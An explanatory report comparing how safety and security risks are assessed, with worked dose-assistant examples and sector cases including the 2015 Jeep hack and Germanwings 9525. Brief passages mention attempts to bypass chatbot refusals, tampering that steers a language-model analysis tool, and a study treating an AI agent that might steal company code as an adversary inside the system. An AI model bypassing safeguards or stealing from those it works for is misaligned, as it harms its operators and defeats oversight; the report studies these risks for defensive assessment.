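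Whether an incident counts as safety or security may determine whether official guidance covers it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its revised guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a "possible" Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map sets no deadlines. If NIST wrote only Part A, the guidance would not cover misuse that isn't a cybersecurity incident.

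McGregor instead divides incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse. This is less tidy than a single definition because the groups use different criteria. Accidents and misuse differ by intent, while a security incident is one in which the AI system is the target. But it lets an investigator classify the nephew's case as misuse, rather than as an attack on the chatbot or an accident.

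### Counting intentional and unintentional harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers have collected from published classifications, is a common source of figures on how many AI risks are intentional. In its first version, from 2024, the researchers labelled a little over a third of the risks intentional and about the same share unintentional. The source documents did not make the intent clear for the rest.

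These figures count the risks that documents mention, including ones that have never happened. If ten documents mention AI-designed weapons and one mentions confusing pounds with kilograms, the repository will contain more entries for weapons, even if the weapons never appear and parents confuse the units every week. The near-even split therefore shows that authors worry about both kinds of risk, but it doesn't measure how much of the harm from AI is deliberate.

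An incident database comes closer to measuring real harm because it collects reports of events. But somebody has to notice an event, connect it with AI and report it. Suppose that in one year 2,000 parents make the father's mistake and three people copy the nephew. Newspapers cover all three criminal trials and one of the overdoses. In a database built from news reports, 75 percent of the incidents would be intentional, when the true share was about 0.15 percent. A database could also understate the intentional share, since competent criminals try to avoid detection.

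Both kinds of count also depend on how people label incidents. News reports often leave a user's motive unclear, and one entry may describe a single victim or a fraud against thousands. A database could reduce these problems by separately recording who acted, what that person apparently intended, whether a safeguard failed and how many people were harmed. To calculate a rate from these records, researchers would still need to know how often people used the system without harming anyone, which usually only the company running it knows.

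## Can accidents and attacks share one risk assessment?

A company that knows how often people use its system can forecast accidents from past ones. If the dose assistant caused ten accidental overdoses in its last 10 million requests, and neither the software nor its users change much, it will probably cause about ten in the next 10 million. Past attacks are a poorer guide to future ones, because one person who discovers a reliable way to cause overdoses could exceed the old total in an afternoon. Still, an accident and an attack can end in the same overdose, so an assessor who has studied one can reuse much of that work for the other, though the estimate of likelihood is the hardest part to reuse.

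### Averages and worst cases

For accidents, engineers usually calculate an expected value. With one kind of failure and one kind of harm, this is a single product:

Expected accidental harm = N × p × s

*N* is the number of uses, *p* is the probability that any one use triggers the failure, and *s* is the severity of the harm when it does.

An attacker doesn't wait for a failure to happen by chance. He looks for the attack that does the most damage, so the designer tries to make the worst attack as mild as possible:

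Smallest achievable worst-case harm = min over d in D of [ max over a in A of L(d, a) ]

Here *d* is a design, *D* is the set of designs the company could build, *a* is an attack, and *A* is the set of attacks open to the adversary. *L(d, a)* is the loss that attack *a* causes against design *d*. The company finds the attack with the greatest loss for each design, then picks the design for which that loss is smallest. Suppose one design stops every attack that uses a stolen password but would let a forged software update harm 40 patients, while a second limits the harm from either attack to 12 patients. The second design is better by this measure, because an adversary facing the first would choose the forged update.

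The two calculations can give very different results for the same repair. Suppose the dose assistant misreads 100 rare combinations of drug name and abbreviation, and suggests ten times the right dose whenever a request contains one. The combinations are equally likely, and one request in a million contains one of them by chance. If every wrong suggestion leads to one overdose, 10 million requests produce 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 1 = 10 overdoses on average. Engineers then fix 99 of the combinations, which cuts the expected number to 0.1.

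A malicious employee who knows the remaining combination can type it into 20 orders and get 20 wrong doses. Qi and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker who controls a route to a failure may cause it every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million uses.

| | 100 triggers | 1 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidental overdoses in 10 million requests | 10 | 0.1 |
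| Average number of random guesses needed to find a trigger | 1 million | 100 million |
| Success rate of an attacker who knows a remaining trigger | 100% | 100% |

The repairs do help against an attacker who has to search. At one random guess per second, finding a trigger would take about 12 days on average before the repairs and a little over three years after them. But few serious attackers guess at random, and one who finds a trigger can sell or publish it.

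AI developers use both expected-value and worst-case calculations. Qi and colleagues describe ordinary safety training as an expected-value approach, in which a developer collects many prohibited requests and trains the model to answer them less often. *Adversarial training* is closer to a worst-case approach, because the developer trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail as badly as possible. Researchers often lose confidence in a security defence after a single successful attack, but they consider a safety measure successful if it prevents most accidents.

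A defence that fails against attackers can still help prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues cite 2019 research in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made image-recognition models much better at handling common kinds of image corruption. They warn that an organisation preoccupied with strong adversaries may neglect such cheap measures. They also see the opposite bias in developers' reports on language models. One 2023 report used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI. Word counts are weak evidence of how a company works, but these fit the complaint that such reports seldom discussed attacks systematically.

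### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

The standard definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues that the definition of security risk should not include probability. He grants that a flaw nobody knows about will cause harm at some natural frequency, like any other fault. Once somebody has built an exploit for it, the chance of harm depends on whether a person with the skill and access also has the motive, which can change overnight without any change to the machine. Ladkin asks how an engineer could estimate the probability that such a person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something.

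His example is a safety device in a large building that cuts the power when current leaks, as it might through a person's body. Based on experience, analysts expect it to malfunction once a year and accept the risk on that basis. An intruder then reprograms the device through the building's smart meter to make it malfunction. Staff reset it, and the intruder does the same the next day. The device now malfunctions daily, 365 times as often as the analysts estimated.

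Ladkin would replace probability with a scale of how few barriers remain:

1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows about it, but nobody has a way to exploit it.
3. An *exploit* exists, meaning code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to cause a hazard.
4. There is also a route for getting the exploit into this particular system.
5. The exploit is in place and only has to run.

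An attack through the system's ordinary inputs, like that of the employee who types the remaining drug combination, needs only level 3 because the attacker has nothing to install. Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the hazard, which he takes from the existing safety analysis. He also records whether the attack changes the system internally and whether a person must trigger it. He calls the result "possibilistic" because it describes what an attacker could do without forecasting whether anyone will.

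His objection is strongest for rare, targeted attacks but too sweeping for common ones. A quarrel with a lover may also affect how well a pilot reads a dial, yet engineers still study how often pilots make mistakes. Some attacks are also frequent enough to count. If a company that hosts a chatbot sees 50,000 attempts a month to bypass its refusals, and 0.4 percent succeed, it can expect about 200 successes next month and hire enough staff to deal with them. But the estimate would soon be out of date. If somebody published a trick that worked 60 percent of the time, the same 50,000 attempts would produce 30,000 successes.

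For rarer attacks, an analyst may still be able to estimate what an attacker would need. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) says that the argument for a system's safety should state its assumptions about attackers, including their nature and resources. Fewer people could carry out an attack that requires a year of work and a bribed engineer than one that requires only a web browser. Ladkin's scale could give both attacks the same level and severity, although he suggests also grading exploits by how hard they are to use. He also allows that engineers might estimate how many undiscovered vulnerabilities a system contains, as they already do for undiscovered bugs. None of this gives a reliable probability that a particular enemy will attack next year. An assessor who needs one should probably give a range and say who supplied it.

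### Design basis events and threats

Engineers can avoid some of these forecasts by agreeing in advance on what a system has to survive. A *design basis event* is a stated worst case that the design must withstand. For a nuclear plant, one example is a tsunami, and Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building. A *design basis threat* applies the same idea to attackers, and describes who they are, what they can do and how they might reach the system.

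The hospital might describe the attacker as an outsider with one stolen staff password, widely available hacking tools and a month to work, but no help from anyone at the supplier. This description defines *A*, the set of attacks in the worst-case formula. The engineers can then test whether such a person could change a dose, without guessing how many such people exist.

Somebody still has to decide which threats are credible, and that decision is partly a forecast. If the hospital leaves out bribed employees of the supplier, it is assuming that they are rare or that somebody else will stop them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish resilience to threats within the design basis from resilience to threats beyond it, including those the engineers dismissed and those nobody imagined. They consider the second kind much harder to achieve. Extra resources and more varied equipment may help,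 but they cost more and can make the system worse at handling the events it was designed for. The possibility of recovery also matters, because a hospital may be able to treat an overdose in time but cannot make stolen patient records secret again.

Design basis threats also go out of date. Attackers who meet a better password check may look for another way in, whereas a higher sea wall has no effect on tsunamis. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls become less effective as attackers and their technology improve, which may shorten the useful life of equipment that still works.

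Bloomfield and Rushby expect that it will be difficult to list enough worst cases for AI to cover everything important. A chatbot that withstands months of attacks by an expert might still fail against a teenager who phrases a request oddly. A developer can reasonably publish a design basis threat for its model, as long as nobody reads it as a promise that the model will withstand every weaker attacker.

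### What vulnerability scores leave out

Security specialists have quicker ways of ranking dangers, and some AI researchers have proposed borrowing them. *Threat modelling* means working out who might attack a system and how. Scoring schemes such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and DREAD then rank weaknesses by how serious they are and how likely somebody is to exploit them. One proposal is to pay members of the public to report harms from AI and to rank the reports with similar scores.

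Khlaaf objects that these methods protect a system from its surroundings, so they are poorly suited to measuring the harm it does to people. Nobody had attacked the dose assistant when it multiplied correctly by an outdated weight, and an assessor looking for ways to break in might have found nothing to score. A flaw that lets outsiders change a number could also get the same basic score in a quiz program as in a hospital, although only the hospital's patients are in danger. Khlaaf adds that the scores are subjective, lack academic rigour, and rate single vulnerabilities rather than the whole design.

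She recommends keeping threat modelling, since attackers can manipulate a model into causing harm, but doing it within a broader safety assessment. She says that a threat "can be considered as a type of hazard". Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system, so by that definition an intruder would be a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. The difference has little practical effect, because either way the assessor records "the assistant uses a wrong weight" once and lists both the typing mistake and the intruder beneath it.

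An assessor who counts only injuries would leave out leaks of information, such as the theft of patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that leaks can also make later attacks easier, because stolen design details can help attackers plan them.

### STPA-Sec

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends STPA to cover attacks. STPA starts from losses and examines the commands that could lead to them. In the extended version, STPA-Sec, security specialists work with the people who know and operate the system. Together they look for vulnerable states that could lead to a loss before they study particular attackers.

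Most of the steps are the same for attacks as for accidents. The team adds intentional acts in the last step, when it explains how each unsafe command could come about. With the dose assistant, the doctor might order 420 milligrams because the copied weight was old or because an intruder had changed it. Fetching the current weight from the hospital's record would prevent both errors, but it would not help if the intruder had changed the record itself. This is a good reason to write out the hostile scenario even when the accidental one already has a remedy.

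This approach works well for Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges. The automatic controller had incorrect information about how fast the centrifuges were spinning and ordered them to speed up when they were already at their maximum. A broken sensor could have caused the same error. Engineers who had asked what would happen if the speed reading were wrong could have found the danger without knowing who might falsify the reading, or why.

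The method's developers reported promising early case studies and planned a formal comparison with security specialists using traditional techniques. That comparison would be more convincing, because developers' case studies of their own method are only modest evidence. *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* reports limitations found in using STPA-Sec, especially on systems whose main job is to pass data along. This matters for AI products, many of which largely move documents and messages into and out of a model.

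Recent work on AI has used ordinary STPA to find both accidental and hostile causes of hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool that uses a language model to help engineers write hazard analyses. The diagram includes the model, the software that checks its answers, a voting procedure, the gate that releases finished reports and the engineer on call. Several of the hazards require no attacker, such as the tool failing to log a call to the model or emailing a report while errors remain unresolved. In another, someone tampers with the description of the system under study and so steers the whole analysis. The paper derives a safety constraint from each hazard. The researchers had built the tool themselves, and a list of hazards doesn't show how often any of them would occur, but the example shows that one diagram can include both kinds of cause. In Mylius's 2025 study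 of an AI agent, the agent itself might steal the company's code, so the adversary was a component inside the system boundary.

### Security-informed safety

Many organisations already have a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues reuse that case and ask of each claim what would change if some of the people involved were hostile. The hazards stay the same, but the judgement of how likely each one is to lead to an accident may change.

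This is partly because safety engineers rely on layers of protection that fail independently. Suppose the copied weight is wrong in one order in 1,000, and a nurse who compares it with the chart misses the error one time in 100. If these failures are unrelated, both happen in one order in 100,000. An intruder who changes the weight in both the copy and the chart defeats both layers at once, so multiplying the two rates no longer gives the probability that both fail.

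Their accompanying risk assessment has eight steps, which the team repeats as needed:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and any existing analyses.
2. Identify who or what might threaten it.
3. Adjust the description so that it has enough detail to study those threats.
4. Make a preliminary analysis of consequences, weaknesses and existing defences.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, starting with the most harmful.
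6. Match the scenarios to possible attackers and rank them by risk.
7. Review the defences, and check whether the design basis threats were reasonable.
8. Report the results to the people who need them.

They illustrate the effect on a safety case with an outline for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. In the original outline, the claim that the device would cope with future events covered only non-malicious ones, such as a failed component. The revised version adds malicious events, and also covers tampering in the supply chain and attackers who use the device to reach other equipment. The evidence can't be taken on trust either, because a compromised testing tool could insert hostile code or hide what it had found.

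Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of a safety case has to deal with security explicitly, and that this will sometimes require design changes. Outlining where the argument changes does not show that the revised device is harder to attack. They also expect conflicts between safety and security. A password on an infusion pump may keep out an intruder but also delay a nurse who needs to stop the drug immediately. *Security-Informed Safety*, a later paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, applies the approach to the safety justification of a smart device.

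The approach now has official backing in Britain. NPSA's *Security-informed safety*, a web page of the National Protective Security Authority, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security, and repeats the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan is a useful warning, but security alone doesn't make a system safe, as the dose assistant showed when it suggested 420 milligrams on a night when nobody had broken into it.

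Researchers have tried the approach on self-driving vehicles, where it has to cover conventional software as well as machine learning. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* considers an attacker who sends false data to the component that sets a vehicle's target speed. The vehicle could then hit an obstacle that its sensors had correctly detected, or brake suddenly in the middle of a junction. Better training of the perception model would not prevent either outcome. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a plan to test machine learning in friendly and hostile conditions and gather the results in one assurance case. Such a case needs settled requirements, which developers of new technology often don't have. University of York guidance suggests that these developers follow a British code of practice on vehicle security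 and safety as far as the project allows.

### Separate analyses with planned exchanges

*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) keeps safety and security as separate disciplines. Its Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) lets each team use its own methods, but the teams agree in advance on *synchronisation points*, at which they exchange the information the other needs. They also record links between their documents, so that a change in one analysis prompts a check of the other.

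At one such point, the hospital's security team might report that an old supplier account can still change patients' recorded weights. The safety team would then reconsider its estimate of how often those weights are wrong. Later, the safety team might add an emergency button that skips the dose limit, and the security team would check whether an intruder could press it. Each team has to recognise which of its findings matter to the other, but doesn't have to learn how to do the other's work.

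Secrecy is a practical reason for working this way. Qi and colleagues write that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security ones, because security details could expose its own weaknesses. Similarly, a hospital might want every nurse to read the safety analysis but very few people to read a list of ways to break in.

Johnson's case studies include an insulin pump, railway signalling, digital forensics and the principles that British regulators use to assess nuclear sites. She describes her evaluation as partial and reports that the framework had "some utility" in mapping relationships between safety and security and in finding organisational gaps, such as unclear responsibilities. The result is modest but addresses a common problem. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026), which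 describes a trial on a British defence specification, observes that the outputs of separate disciplines "do not naturally converge". The project produced a single set of requirements covering safety, security and how people would use the equipment. Until then, according to the British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), there were no worked examples of bringing safety and human factors into its programme for designing secure systems.

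For a small team with a new product, STPA-Sec probably takes the least effort, because everybody can work from one diagram. A manufacturer with an approved safety case has more reason to revise it, because starting again would waste effort. SSAF suits large organisations whose specialists already work separately, provided that somebody has the authority to settle disagreements when those specialists meet.

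All three approaches are better at sharing knowledge of what could go wrong than at combining the likelihoods. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a non-profit network of engineers, has adopted Johnson's framework, and SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) explains how to build a joint argument with it. In the summer of 2025, SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* was still writing its guidance on evaluating the risks themselves, including how to weigh a safety risk against a security risk when reducing one increases the other. The designer of the infusion pump has to decide now, without that guidance, whether a nurse needs a password to stop the drug.

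## How do established sectors handle safety and security?

An infusion pump is a medical device, so its designer must also satisfy a regulator. Regulators of cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have had to settle similar conflicts between keeping intruders out and letting people act quickly. In all four sectors, engineers had mature methods for preventing accidents before they worried much about cyberattacks, and rules about those attacks came later. The sectors differ in how firmly they connect their safety and security rules, and they have only begun to add rules for AI.

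### Cars

Suppose a car with automatic braking fails to brake when somebody steps into the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes different standards for different possible causes of the failure. In each standard, the system is some or all of the vehicle's electronics, and the driver, the pedestrian and the weather are part of its environment.

If a short circuit disabled the brake controller, the relevant standard is ISO 26262. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers only hazards that arise when safety-related electronics malfunction. The first edition (ISO, 2011) explicitly excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

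That was a serious omission for cars that rely on cameras. Low sun might dazzle a camera so that the software doesn't recognise the pedestrian, even though every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which arise from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification (nobody required the car to cope with low sun) or in performance (the car was required to cope with low sun but can't). The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and remote operators whose messages affect the car's decisions.

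ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard for cybersecurity risks in road vehicles, such as an intruder switching off the brakes over a network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers how to manage these risks from a vehicle's concept to its disposal. According to *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), a summary by co-publisher SAE International, the standard applies only to electronics whose development or modification began after its publication, so many cars now on the road predate it. The standard isn't itself legally mandatory, but it helps manufacturers comply with a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, which the European Union applies when it approves new cars.

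The newest document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers errors in AI inside the vehicle, such as a trained model missing pedestrians with umbrellas because its training images contained very few of them. It also covers the vehicle's interaction with outside AI that can affect its safety, such as a roadside system that detects objects, but not the development of that outside system. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, as Bloomfield and Rushby would probably recommend.

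In its introduction, ISO describes the AI document as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and the list of related publications omits the cybersecurity standard. A manufacturer worried that someone had planted false images in its training data would therefore probably have to bring in its security team separately. The current text may soon change, because ISO marked the AI document for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

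The separation between accidents and attacks was deliberate. *Security and Safety Modelling in Embedded Systems* (Mazzini, Favaro and colleagues, 2014) describes a debate in the ISO 26262 committee in 2013 over whether to add security to the standard. One side argued that the two fields need different skills and should remain separate, with agreed points of contact between the teams. Others suggested combining some of the analysis, for example by listing attacks alongside component failures. The 2018 edition largely followed the first proposal and requires organisations to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity specialists. ISO/SAE 21434 also links the two fields by requiring security engineers to rate harm to safety, among other kinds of harm, when they assess an attack.

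The standards still do not clearly cover some behaviour. ISO 21448 excludes both cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. For example, a driver might hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand on it, and then go to sleep. No component has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked the car's network. A manufacturer could argue that this is feature abuse, or that it is foreseeable misuse, which ISO 21448 does cover, because drivers predictably do such things. The standard's scope does not settle which description is right.

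### The 2015 Jeep recall

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take control of a Jeep remotely through its Uconnect radio, which had a cellular connection. *ODI Resume* (2016), a report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that they affected the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition.

The manufacturer was FCA US, part of Fiat Chrysler. According to a chronology that FCA US (2015) gave the regulator, the radio had an unintentionally open communications port that accepted commands without checking who sent them. An outside company had found the weakness during a security test in January 2014. The radio's supplier immediately began work on improvements, and FCA US put the first of them into new 2015 models that July. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year for an update.

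FCA US first planned to handle the problem as a product improvement. On 14 July 2015, an internal committee approved free software updates and letters to customers. The regulator received the researchers' report on 20 July and asked for a formal safety recall on 21 July, the day *Wired* published its story about the hack. By 23 July, Sprint, the cellular carrier, had closed the open port nationwide, which blocked long-range attacks without any action by owners. The committee decided that day that the weakness was not a "defect" under US law, but agreed to a safety recall anyway.

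The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) stressed that an attack required extensive knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. It also acknowledged that an attack could expose the occupants and people nearby to injury. FCA US's *Statement* (2015), which announced the recall, said "No defect has been found" and pointed out that unauthorised manipulation of a car is a crime. Meanwhile, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened an inquiry into the recall, called the problem a "software security defect condition".

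FCA US's letter to Jeep owners, *Important Safety Recall*, then gave a third account, which was that the company had decided that a safety defect existed. US regulations prescribe that phrase for recall letters, so it probably shows little about what the company believed.

Nobody is known to have been hurt. NHTSA reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking and could not confirm a single case. Most of the reports were about radios, navigation or air conditioning, and 26 arrived after the *Wired* story. An assessor who estimated the risk from past incidents would have put it at zero, even though two people had just shown they could disable the brakes. The Jeep was already at level 4 on Ladkin's scale of remaining barriers, because a working exploit and a route into the vehicle both existed. Closing the port removed the long-range route, but a short-range one, of about 30 metres, stayed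 open until 27 July. FCA US said the short-range route affected only the roughly 3 percent of owners who subscribed to a mobile hot spot.

The system boundary also mattered. Harman, which made the radio, sold similar ones to other carmakers. Fortune (2016) reported that regulators found only Fiat Chrysler's vehicles affected, because the others had safety systems that would block a hacker. An investigator who examined only the radios would have found them much alike, because the danger came from what a hacker could reach through them.

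US recall law asks whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death. This is close to a definition of safety by the direction of harm, so the attacker's criminal intent did not take the problem out of the safety regulator's hands. In April 2016, NHTSA (2016) proposed guidance that would have made the principle explicit for cybersecurity. It listed five factors for deciding when a weakness is a safety defect:

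1. how long ago somebody discovered it
2. how much expertise an attacker needs
3. how easily an attacker can find out how the system works
4. how long the opportunity to attack lasts
5. how specialised the attacker's equipment must be

NHTSA's factors would have given a mixed result for the Jeep. FCA US had known about the weakness for 18 months, but exploiting it took two experts a great deal of work. The factors resemble Ladkin's barriers, but NHTSA proposed using them to help estimate the probability of an attack, and Ladkin thinks engineers shouldn't try to estimate that.

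The final version did not include the list. After reading the public comments, NHTSA (2016) restricted the bulletin to automated safety technology and left cybersecurity for later guidance, while insisting that it still had authority over cybersecurity. The bulletin retains the principle that if engineers know the cause of a hazard in software, a defect exists even if the software has never failed on the road. This principle suits the Jeep case well.

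FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles as repaired, or almost 99 percent, which is unusually high for a recall. The company achieved this partly by sending software over the same kind of network connection the researchers had used to get in, which let it repair cars without the owners visiting a dealer.

### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971. They begin with the device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, and estimate the probability and severity of the resulting harm. They then reduce the risks and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. The system boundary usually encloses the device and its accessories. Users such as nurses are outside it, but the manufacturer still has to study how they will use the device and what mistakes they might make.

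This process allows manufacturers to consider attackers, and the 2019 edition lists data and systems security among the risks it applies to. But the process involves estimating the probability of harm. A pump manufacturer can count how often a valve sticks, but it may have no record of people breaking into pumps. By the early 2010s, hospitals were connecting more of their equipment to networks, yet a manufacturer could conscientiously complete its risk file and include very little about intruders.

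The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in October 2014 with guidance on what manufacturers should say about cybersecurity when they apply to sell a new device. The FDA asked them to identify threats and weaknesses, estimate the likely effect on patients and explain their safeguards. It also warned them against security controls that unreasonably hinder access in an emergency. For the infusion pump, this suggests requiring a password to raise the dose but not to stop the drug. But some patients need a continuous drip to keep their blood pressure up, and a malicious visitor could harm one of them by pressing "stop". An alarm at the nurses' station when someone stops the drug might be better than a password.

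In July 2015, the month of the Jeep recall, the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital network could change the dose. Neither flaw was known to have harmed anyone.

But FDA guidance isn't binding. A manufacturer could choose another approach, and the FDA had to base its demands on its general powers to require that devices be safe and effective. Congress changed this in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. Applications for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must now include a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. Manufacturers must also have processes for keeping the device secure and issuing updates, and must supply a list of its software components. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital can use these lists to check which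 of its devices contain it, instead of waiting for each supplier to find out.

The FDA revised its guidance in 2023 and again in 2025. It now recommends a security risk assessment alongside the ISO 14971 safety assessment, on the grounds that past data can't show how likely an attack is. Security engineers instead assess how easily somebody could exploit each weakness. They pass a finding to the safety assessment if an attack could injure a patient, and safety engineers review any security control that could delay treatment. This looks much like Johnson's framework, which also has separate analyses with planned exchanges between them.

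For AI, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on devices with AI-enabled software. Manufacturers would describe the model, the data behind it, how well it works for different groups of patients and how they will watch for declining performance. The draft covers attacks, such as planting false training data, as well as ordinary errors, which ISO's document on AI in cars doesn't obviously do. A separate FDA policy lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a *predetermined change control plan*. If the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans wants to retrain it every year, the plan specifies what may change and which tests the new version must pass. Changes within the plan need no new application. The plan would not cover using the program to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

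### Aviation

Aircraft certification starts from each system's function in a particular aircraft, as the 737 MAX showed, and engineers analyse how failures and crew errors could endanger the flight. Two matching standards, the American DO-326A and the European ED-202A, set out a separate process for attacks. The process covers *intentional unauthorized electronic interaction*, such as malicious software or forged data reaching a flight computer, but not physical attacks or radio jamming, which other rules cover.

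The safety and security processes are linked through the consequences of failure. If a failure analysis shows that a wrong altitude reading could be catastrophic, the security engineers have to protect that reading accordingly. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added a requirement for such protection to its certification rules for large airplanes. The FAA had for years imposed similar conditions on individual aircraft types, and in 2024 it proposed a general rule. However, neither process is designed to find every conflict between a physical security measure and flight safety.

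On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf at 38,000 feet when the captain left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and the aircraft descended as selected. The captain returned to find the cockpit door locked and could not break it down. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft struck a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

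Regulators had required stronger cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. On this Airbus A320, crew members outside could enter an emergency code that would unlock the door after a delay, in case both pilots lost consciousness. Someone inside could cancel the request and disable the keypad for several minutes. Without that override, a hijacker could get in by threatening a flight attendant for the code. The door worked as designed, and the official French investigation listed the security requirements behind its design among the reasons nobody could get in to stop the descent.

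Mazzini and colleagues observed the year before the Germanwings crash that classical safety engineering "assumes trustworthy operators". The cockpit door's designers made a similar assumption about security. They expected threats to come from the cabin, so they let the person in the cockpit override anyone outside. The crash is difficult to classify for the same reason. It was a security event by intent, because the co-pilot meant to kill everybody on board. But if the system is the aircraft with its crew, it was a safety event by direction of harm, because the system harmed the people and the mountainside. It was not an unauthorized electronic interaction, since the co-pilot was authorised to turn the knob.

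A cockpit door that opens from outside would have given the captain a chance to intervene, but it would also have helped a hijacker. Redesigning the lock could not remove this conflict, so regulators focused on people instead. Within days of the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. The French investigators' recommendations concentrated on pilots' mental health, including when doctors should break confidentiality and how pilots who seek treatment can avoid losing their income. In 2016, EASA let airlines decide, after assessing the risks, whether to keep the two-person rule. Several German airlines dropped it the next year, arguing that it didn't make flights safer and that swapping people in and out of the cockpit created new risks.

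European work on approving AI in aviation has so far concentrated on machine learning that helps a pilot or works with one, and has mostly put off systems that would act without human supervision. EASA published successive editions of a concept paper, the second in 2024, and made its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025. Applicants must describe the conditions in which the AI will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and assess security as well as safety. A developer could meet these requirements for a narrow program, such as one that recognises runways in camera images.

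### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so as to protect workers, the public and the environment from radiation. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other intentional unauthorised acts involving nuclear material or facilities. The security definition is plainly about intent. The safety definition is less clear on this point, but the IAEA has explained in its glossary that safety concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. Sabotage of a reactor's cooling pumps is therefore a problem for both safety and security specialists.

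In nuclear power, the system is the plant, including its staff and procedures. Engineers analyse a set of possible accidents, called design basis events, and the state defines the attackers the plant must be protected against, called the design basis threat. The state has a large role in security because the company running a plant can't be expected to know what a foreign government or terrorist group is planning, and can't maintain an army to stop it.

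Safety and security measures can conflict. Fences, locked doors and guards delay intruders, but they also delay firefighters and can trap staff during an evacuation. In its safety requirements for nuclear plant design, the IAEA states that safety and security measures must not compromise one another. A 2010 report by an advisory group noted that some measures serve both purposes, such as a thick containment building that keeps radiation in and an aircraft out. Since 2009, the United States has legally required plant operators to check whether a planned change to security arrangements would harm safety, and whether a planned change to equipment would harm security. For example, a new fence might block the route for an emergency generator.

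A legal duty doesn't make the safety and security communities work together. Qi and colleagues note that as recently as 2023, the IAEA suggested that specialists in the two fields would benefit from more collaboration and shared knowledge. This is a mildly discouraging precedent for AI, since the nuclear industry has few sites, strong regulators and decades of practice.

Nuclear regulators have moved cautiously on AI. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and US regulators published a joint paper of principles. The paper, which is not a standard, advises operators to consider what would happen if the AI failed and to give it only a role they can justify. A plant that uses AI to predict when pumps need maintenance can mostly fit it into existing rules, because an engineer still decides how to act on the prediction. Letting AI control the reactor would be much harder to justify.

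### The four sectors compared

| | Inside the boundary | Rules for accidents | Rules for attacks | Where they must meet | Added for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cars** | The vehicle's electronics | ISO 26262 for malfunctions, ISO 21448 for harm without one | ISO/SAE 21434 and a UN regulation | Required communication between teams; safety is one of the damages an attack can cause | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), for AI inside the vehicle |
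| **Medical devices** | The device and its accessories | ISO 14971 | FDA guidance since 2014, US statute since 2022 | Each assessment passes on findings that affect the other | FDA draft guidance (2025) and advance approval of planned changes |
| **Aviation** | The aircraft's systems, with assumptions about the crew | Certification by function and severity of failure | DO-326A and ED-202A for electronic interference, other rules for physical attacks | The severity of a failure determines how much protection it needs | EASA concept papers and a 2025 proposal |
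| **Nuclear power** | The plant, its staff and its procedures | IAEA safety standards, national licences | IAEA security guidance, a threat defined by the state | Neither may compromise the other; a legal duty in the US | Joint principles from three regulators (2024) |

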